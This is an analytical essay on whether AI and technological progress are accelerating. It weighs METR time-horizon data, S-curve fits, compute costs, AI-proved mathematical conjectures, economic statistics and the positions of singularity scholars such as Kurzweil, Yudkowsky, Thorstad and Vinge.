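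A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by about 10% a month, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 21% a month, so a change from one to the other is faster than exponential. For example, if four successive doublings take 7, 5.6, 4.5 and 3.6 months, the horizon grows 16-fold in just under 21 months. With a fixed doubling time of seven months, it would grow only about eightfold. (Even a doubling time that keeps shrinking need not take the horizon to infinity, as Ord showed.)

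It is less clear whether the growth rate is still rising. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure, equivalent to about 110 days, would continue the trend. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the doubling time might already have fallen to four months in 2024. In that case the doubling time has barely changed since, and progress shifted once from a slower exponential to a faster one.

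### Are the measurements good enough?

METR has had to change its tests as models mastered them. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. The recent part of the curve therefore rests on different, less certain measurements than the early part.

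The uncertainty for a single model can be very large. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the latest rate. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

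The doubling time is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people, for instance, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and true progress would be faster than reported.

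Researchers also disagree about whether human time is the right scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. The same improvement is therefore less than one percentage point when measured by accuracy, but tenfold when measured by task length.

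This objection weakens any claim that AI in general is improving exponentially, but it doesn't remove the evidence of faster progress on METR's chosen scale. Human time is a reasonable choice because employers pay for it. A different scale could make the acceleration look stronger. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the step from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks is much harder for models than the step from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones, although both are tenfold increases. If so, models must overcome a larger increase in difficulty each month to keep time horizons growing at a steady exponential rate.

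### S-curves that the next models broke

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so by their estimate growth had already begun to slow.

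Their S-curve had an average squared error of about 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they chose the S-curve to minimise this error, whereas METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. With ordinary squared error, predicting 20 minutes for a model with a 10-minute horizon counts the same as predicting 130 minutes for one with a 120-minute horizon, so the few most recent models largely determine the fit.

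Later measurements allow a better test. An S-curve that starts near zero grows fastest when it reaches half its ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, the leading models around June 2025. If growth was fastest then, the ceiling should be roughly three to four hours. METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. The whole confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was above the ceiling.

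Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which a system's capability is the product of two S-curves. One represents the basic language model and the other training to reason step by step, which companies began to add in 2024. When two quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates roughly add, so reasoning could keep overall growth fast while the basic models levelled off. The fitted reasoning curve grew fastest in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then began to flatten.

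METR's November measurements show no such flattening. Ge and colleagues could reply that another breakthrough has since arrived, because they said one would sustain growth. To make that reply testable, they would have to specify beforehand what counts as a breakthrough, just as defenders of stacked S-curves would have to specify when the next curve is late. Ge and colleagues presented their model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. The S-curves of Jin and colleagues describe the numbers of notable systems and papers, so longer time horizons neither confirm nor refute them.

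People who expected faster acceleration have made mistakes too. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very rapid progress in 2025. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, more than three times what GPT-5 achieved. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon. By March she considered her forecasts much too conservative, but METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to her original median. The two figures were for different tasks.

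### How much of the progress did companies buy?

A rising horizon could reflect rising spending more than accelerating returns. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold a year, computing grew about 2.4-fold during each doubling of the horizon when doublings took seven months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows only about 1.6-fold per doubling, provided that its annual growth rate has not changed.

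If spending has sped up, it accounts for some of the apparent improvement. Companies have also shifted computing power towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Because reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, companies could expand it much faster than their total budgets, but only until it became a large part.

Kurzweil could accept all of this, since his law includes budgets that grow as technology becomes more useful. But budgets cannot grow at recent rates for long. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the leading models had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If a training run now costs $1 billion, thirteen years of such growth would raise the cost to about $88 trillion, most of the world's present annual output.

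AI could also speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure this feedback. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If that is correct, AI may be restoring the feedback that weakened when richer people had fewer children.

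However, Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outside researchers therefore cannot check the estimate. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the estimate covers only one company.

The price of using AI has fallen even faster than the amount of computing used for training has grown. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halves about every three months, while the cost of a transistor historically halved every 17 months. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18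 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold reduction.

A steady 13-fold fall in price each year is very rapid exponential progress, but it would be acceleration only if the percentage rate of improvement kept rising. Lower prices for old abilities also do not make the newest work cheap. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

### Proofs are easier to check than judgement

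AI models settled several open problems in mathematics in late 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. As OpenAI describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about the least room needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers on most random inputs. Scott Aaronson announced the result in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* In December, another Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample.

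A list of famous proofs has some of the weaknesses of a list of milestones, including the one for AI that Modis added in 2025, because people choose the items in hindsight. To measure a rate of progress, someone would have to choose a list of open problems in advance and count how many AI solves each year. Still, all three problems were well known long before AI solved them, so they are not just easier problems that people called important afterward.

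Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress in mathematics may have been so fast because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, which makes the field well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models without outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. It cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check.

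METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. But the horizons differed greatly between fields, and much of the data was less reliable than for software.

Work that depends on judgement has proved harder for AI models. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the best models' test designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates newer ones "borderline above the bar".

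In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the share of assigned research tasks its agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Figures from two dates give only one rate of improvement, and showing acceleration requires comparing at least two.

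Ramez Naam, who had earlier argued that the difficulty of designing minds would prevent an intelligence explosion, used these data to criticise forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the companies' internal results with horizons extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores. The extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours at 80% success, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolations implied.

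Those ratios exaggerate the difference between tests and real work, because they compare each company's models with the best models anywhere. When Naam compared the same models, the gaps were 33-fold and 41-fold. The 80% standard is also demanding if some of the tasks are impossible. If 15% are, a model must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80%. The gap is still large. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

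### From coding to the economy

If AI were already accelerating technology as a whole, its effects should appear in what companies produce. Economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

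If coding makes up about 36% of the work and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, releases will rise by 30%, assuming the rest of the work takes as long as before. Even if coding became instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56%. For a larger increase, AI would have to speed up the remaining work too, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This measure could miss real progress, because a company whose gain grew from 1% to 10% would count the same each time. But the unchanged share is not evidence that the benefits are spreading to more companies at an accelerating rate.

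National statistics give little sign of general acceleration either. Output per hour in American business grew by roughly 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in the 2010s but no faster than around 2000. At 2.5% a year, it takes 28 years to double. Businesses may need years to reorganise around AI, as they did with electric motors, so these figures cannot rule out a later surge. But they do show that a technology can improve very quickly for several years while the economy changes slowly.

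Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, now expects that delay to be much shorter than he once did. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

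Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Patel and Erdil disagree less than their dates of 2030 and 2040 suggest, because Patel's is for expert-level ability and Erdil's is for replacing human work. AI could match every expert in 2030 and still need another decade to take over jobs that require robots, customers' trust or legal permission. But they also disagree about how soon AI will reach expert-level ability, and so about whether its success in mathematics is a good guide to other fields. Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about AI's effect on society mainly because they have different views of how technology has changed in the past, not because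 they disagree about technical facts. That fits this case fairly well, since someone could accept the proofs and METR's measurements and still expect the rest of the economy to take until 2040.

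## How have singularity scholars changed their position?

In 2001, Smart conceded nothing, arguing that an S-curve limits only one substrate and that information processing always moves on to another. He expected a singularity in 20 to 140 years, and called attempts to imagine a future without one "difficult and rare indeed" among people who understood the recent history of computers. By 2005, he accepted Huebner's figures on innovation and objected only to what they left out.

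Other defenders of accelerating change have since made larger concessions. Kurzweil tied his law of accelerating returns more closely to information technology. Several philosophers and AI researchers stopped relying on the historical trend, and some historians still accept the trend but no longer expect it to continue.

### Kurzweil's law becomes a law of information technology

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil applied the law of accelerating returns to all of technology and to any evolutionary process, though he could measure it most precisely in information technology. He kept the broad claim in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he stated the law as a claim that basic measures of information technology follow predictable exponential paths. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) limits the law to certain kinds of technology, chiefly those that handle information,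 in which each advance makes the next one easier to design.

The rationale for the narrower law is that engineers use fast computers to design faster ones, but a fast airliner does not help them design a faster one. Concorde and the crewed speed record therefore no longer count against the law. Processor clock speed still does, because it is a basic measure of information technology and has barely risen in twenty years. Kurzweil can reply that calculations per dollar kept improving, but then he has to say in advance which measures the law covers.

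Kurzweil also has to say which industries his law of accelerating returns covers. He expects food, housing and medicine to become information technologies as software and automated manufacturing take over more of the work. If an industry counts as an information technology only once it starts to improve exponentially, no stall can refute the law. Medicine is a fair test, because Kurzweil has said for many years that sequencing the human genome turned it into an information technology. The number of new drugs per research dollar stopped falling around 2010, but it has not improved nearly as fast as computing.

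Kurzweil has answered the critics who listed stalled technologies by limiting his law to information technology, but this means the law is no longer universal. He hasn't fully accepted this narrower scope. His 2024 book still opens with his six epochs, which run from the physics of the early universe to intelligence spreading through the cosmos, although a law about information technology is no reason to expect such a sequence. He also still expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

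### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a cleaner break in September 2007, in a post on the blog of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI (2007)). He complained that people were mixing three ideas into "Singularity paste", and he gave each one a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
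| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future much stranger | Nobody can predict anything that happens after they arrive | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create still smarter ones | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, producing superintelligence very quickly | Good, Yudkowsky |

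Yudkowsky thought that the three schools' core claims supported one another but that their strong claims tended to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the event horizon school and the intelligence explosion school. The first holds that such forecasts are impossible, and the second holds that progress would become much faster than Moore's law.

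His strong claim about the explosion rests on an analogy with nuclear physics, where a chain reaction grows only if each fission causes more than one other. If each improvement leads to 1.1 more, the fiftieth round contains about 117 improvements for every one at the start. If it leads to only 0.9, the chain dies out after a total of ten improvements for every one at the start. This threshold does not depend on how fast technology improved in the past.

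The philosopher David Chalmers brought the singularity claim, separated from accelerating change, into academic philosophy with "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (*Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2010). He argued that if people build human-level AI, it will probably lead to AI above the human level, and then to AI far above it, unless something prevents this. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step, so his argument did not depend on Kurzweil's dates. He relied instead on what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

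Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute, made a similar case in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012). It appeared in the same Springer volume as Modis's argument that the singularity cannot happen. They listed an end to Moore's law and a shortage of easy discoveries as possible "speed bumps" on the way to human-level AI, whereas a lasting end to exponential progress in computing would refute Kurzweil's position.

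In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky again distinguished an intelligence explosion from a general speeding-up of technology. He asked how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself, which he called the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", and he considered this an open problem. According to the wiki of LessWrong, the forum he founded, the site mostly uses "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion.

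Most of the historical objections do not apply to this claim. Even if the people who chose the milestones created the pattern in them, evolution has no bias towards complexity, and innovation per person peaked in 1873, a machine that could do all the work of AI research might still design a better machine the following year.

Separating the intelligence explosion from the long historical curve does change the subject, but Good had described the intelligence explosion in 1965, before the criticism. Defenders who make this separation can no longer use the curve as evidence or to predict dates. They can claim only that progress will speed up dramatically if AI can do the research, and objections about the difficulty of research still fully apply.

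### Thorstad's case against an explosion

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) focuses on those remaining objections. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only how fast they would improve. The hypothesis requires enormous growth. Some defenders describe machines a hundred or a thousand times more intelligent than people, and Chalmers considers a machine that is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

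Thorstad thinks that such a claim needs very strong evidence and that several considerations weigh against it: researchers make the easy discoveries first, one slow component can hold up an entire process, and factories, energy supplies and the laws of physics impose further limits. He also cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

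The evidence from games is weaker than it looks because, as Ord points out, linear progress in chess ratings is exponential progress in the odds of winning. Thorstad asks defenders of the singularity hypothesis for a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon now grows exponentially, at least for software tasks, but it is not a measure of general intelligence.

A defender could also deny that the claim is extraordinary, because Roodman's hyperbolic curve fits ten thousand years of world output fairly well. But this reply relies on accelerating change as evidence again, so the defender has to answer the objections to the historical record that separating the claim from accelerating change was supposed to avoid.

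Thorstad also disputes Chalmers's argument for the proportionality thesis, which compares Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers argued that a fairly small difference in ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that the argument confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still could not have done his work. Both replies are convincing, the first because one good result early in a field is little evidence about the fiftieth round of improvement.

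His criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom is less decisive. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided the effort spent on improving a system by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement:

rate of improvement = effort / recalcitrance.

Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months while researchers' effort stayed constant. Exponential growth adds a larger amount each month, so constant effort implies that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, in proportion to I, the rate of improvement becomes proportional to I², which produces hyperbolic growth. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

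Thorstad objects that the effort was never constant, because research on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. That is correct, but it changes the model only slightly. The number of transistors per chip (I) rose about three-million-fold in the same period, so the effort needed for each added transistor still fell steeply, roughly as 1/I^0.8. Growth would then be proportional to I^1.8 instead of I², which is still hyperbolic. Thorstad argues more convincingly that intelligence does not rise in step with transistor counts. They grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

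Thorstad also compares intelligence with world population, whose acceleration ended. In the comments on a *Summary* of his paper, a reader asked why an explosion would have to last longer than a few days. Someone, apparently Thorstad, answered that short-lived acceleration produces something like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break would come when people were no longer the most intelligent agents, whatever happened to the growth rate afterwards. On that view, Thorstad could be wrong about how much the end of acceleration matters even if he is right that it would end.

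### Can AI researchers outrun the difficulty?

The best reply to the argument from diminishing returns accepts that ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether the number of AI researchers could grow faster than the difficulty of their work. It assumes that AI does all the research and that the supply of hardware stays fixed, so progress can come only from better software.

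In a simple version, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run twice as many researchers. The next table shows how long each doubling takes if it needs three times as many papers as the last, or only one and a half times as many.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling | Months | Papers needed, rising by half | Months |
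|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress fizzles out. In the second, the workforce grows faster, and the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into eight months. Ord's minimum generation time would stop this long before infinity. Eth and Davidson in effect accept this, since they expect training runs and a shortage of computing power for experiments to slow progress, though not necessarily to prevent an explosion.

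Some singularity scholars use a number r to predict whether software progress will speed up or slow down. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles. In their model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Past data from Epoch AI give a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimate is 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

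These estimates make an explosion plausible, but most of the evidence comes from fields somewhat removed from today's leading AI models, and the range for image recognition is consistent with either an explosion or none. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also stresses that good estimates for frontier AI are hard to get. Even a precise estimate might mislead, because Ord shows that returns measured over a limited stretch may change later, and so can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He adds that models of this kind describe growth in the amount of AI labour, not growth in intelligence.

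Thorstad's bottlenecks need a separate answer, since an r above 1 does not help if some of the work still requires people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes both problems in one model. In the long run, the growth of research capacity depends on the slower of two rates: how fast effective computing power grows, and how fast the remaining human-only tasks stop holding research back. An explosion happens only if the slower rate still outpaces the rising difficulty of research. Thorstad is therefore right that one bottleneck can be enough to prevent an explosion, but only if it shrinks too slowly, which researchers can try to measure.

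Software progress could be dramatic even if it fizzles. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, yet software still improves roughly 30-fold in ten months. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. This is a much smaller claim than predicting growth to a thousand times human intelligence, and Thorstad's paper does less to undermine it.

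AI researchers are divided. In a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines reaching a high general level of ability.

### Big History keeps the curve and drops the infinity

Scholars of Big History, who study the cosmos, life and human society as a single story, changed their position in almost the opposite way to Chalmers. They still hold that change accelerated in the past, a claim Chalmers could do without, but they no longer predict explosive change in the future.

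Andrey Korotayev, who works at HSE University in Moscow, published the main mathematical case in the *Journal of Big History* in 2018. He analysed the milestones that Kurzweil had taken from Modis, and a second series compiled separately by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Both fitted a simple hyperbola almost perfectly:

milestones per year ≈ 2/(t* − t).

Here t is the current year and t* is the year in which the rate becomes infinite. Korotayev found a t* of about 2029 for the first series and 2027 for the second. He noted that these were close to von Foerster's date for infinite population, late in 2026.

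Kurzweil would expect technological change to become explosively fast around the date of a singularity. Korotayev reads that date as an inflection point, after which the pace of change begins a long decline. He and LePoire developed this reading in *The 21st Century Singularity and Global Futures*, a volume they edited for Springer in 2020.

The agreement between the two dates is less impressive than it appears. If milestones arrive at a rate of 2/(t* − t), each wait takes up about half of the time left before t*, so the time left after the last milestone is about as long as the last wait. A list that ends around 1990 after a wait of 30 or 40 years will therefore give a date in the 2020s or early 2030s, whoever compiled it. Two writers of the same generation could easily get similar dates because they agreed on which recent events were important.

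The formula also has to fail soon. With a t* of 2029, it implies a milestone comparable to the Renaissance about every 14 years in 2000 and every two years in 2025. Such a hyperbolic trend must end, but change need not slow down when it does. The rate of change could stop rising and stay very high for a while, as in Ord's scenario for AI.

LePoire gives other reasons to expect a slowdown. One is that world population stopped growing hyperbolically in the 1960s. Another is the history of fundamental physics, in which discoveries came slowly in the time of Galileo and Newton, fastest in the early to mid-twentieth century with relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear physics, and more slowly since. Each topic followed an S-curve, and together they formed a larger one. Physics is a good example of this pattern, but it is only one field, and computing was just beginning when physics was advancing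 fastest.

LePoire also asks what determines how close a civilisation gets to its singularity date before it slows down. He imagines an Industrial Revolution beginning on a planet without fossil fuels. The civilisation's acceleration might follow the same hyperbola for a time but end a step earlier. If so, t* cannot be used to predict when the slowdown will start, because that depends on energy and other resources that are not in the formula.

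The idea that the singularity is an inflection point is older than Korotayev's work. In his 2007 MIRI post, Yudkowsky recalled that the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, had once defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows. He dismissed this as a definition without an argument and asked what would follow from it. LePoire answers that progress would continue, but skills would become obsolete more slowly, and people would have more time to test new technologies and deal with their side effects.

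Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tessaleno Devezas of the University of Beira Interior had raised a related problem in 2011. They asked "How many singularities are near" in the title of their article in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, the journal that also published Modis's milestones and Huebner's count. The plural is useful because an infinity in a population formula, a cluster of recent milestones and a machine that redesigns itself are different things, even if their dates are similar.

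Korotayev and LePoire concede to the critics that the acceleration cannot last, so they agree with Modis about the future. But they defend the long curve of past acceleration with the kind of milestone list that critics consider its weakest evidence. They make a fairly specific forecast that, on the broadest measures, change should stop accelerating at about the present time and then slow for decades. Continued acceleration across most of technology through the 2030s would count strongly against this forecast.

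### Vinge's futures without a singularity

Vernor Vinge gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" at the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco on 15 February 2007, in which he described in detail how the prediction of a singularity might turn out to be false. He still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

In Vinge's account, the failure begins with software. Programmers never learn to make good use of faster machines, and large automation projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers see no reason to buy more powerful hardware, so manufacturers improve their chips more slowly and Moore's law ends, perhaps long before chips reach a physical limit. People later call the period the Age of Failed Dreams. Vinge sketched three futures that might follow: a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, a long golden age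 of peace and gradual improvement, and a cycle of disasters and recoveries.

Vinge's answer to the critics is better than Smart's was six years earlier. He accepted that a trend can end because of weak demand, as happened with supersonic travel, and he described warning signs that anyone could look for. The main one has not appeared. Since 2007, programmers have used enormous amounts of extra computing power to train AI, and demand for advanced chips has soared. This is evidence against the kind of failure Vinge described, but a singularity could still fail to happen for another reason, such as AI research getting harder faster than AI gets better at it.
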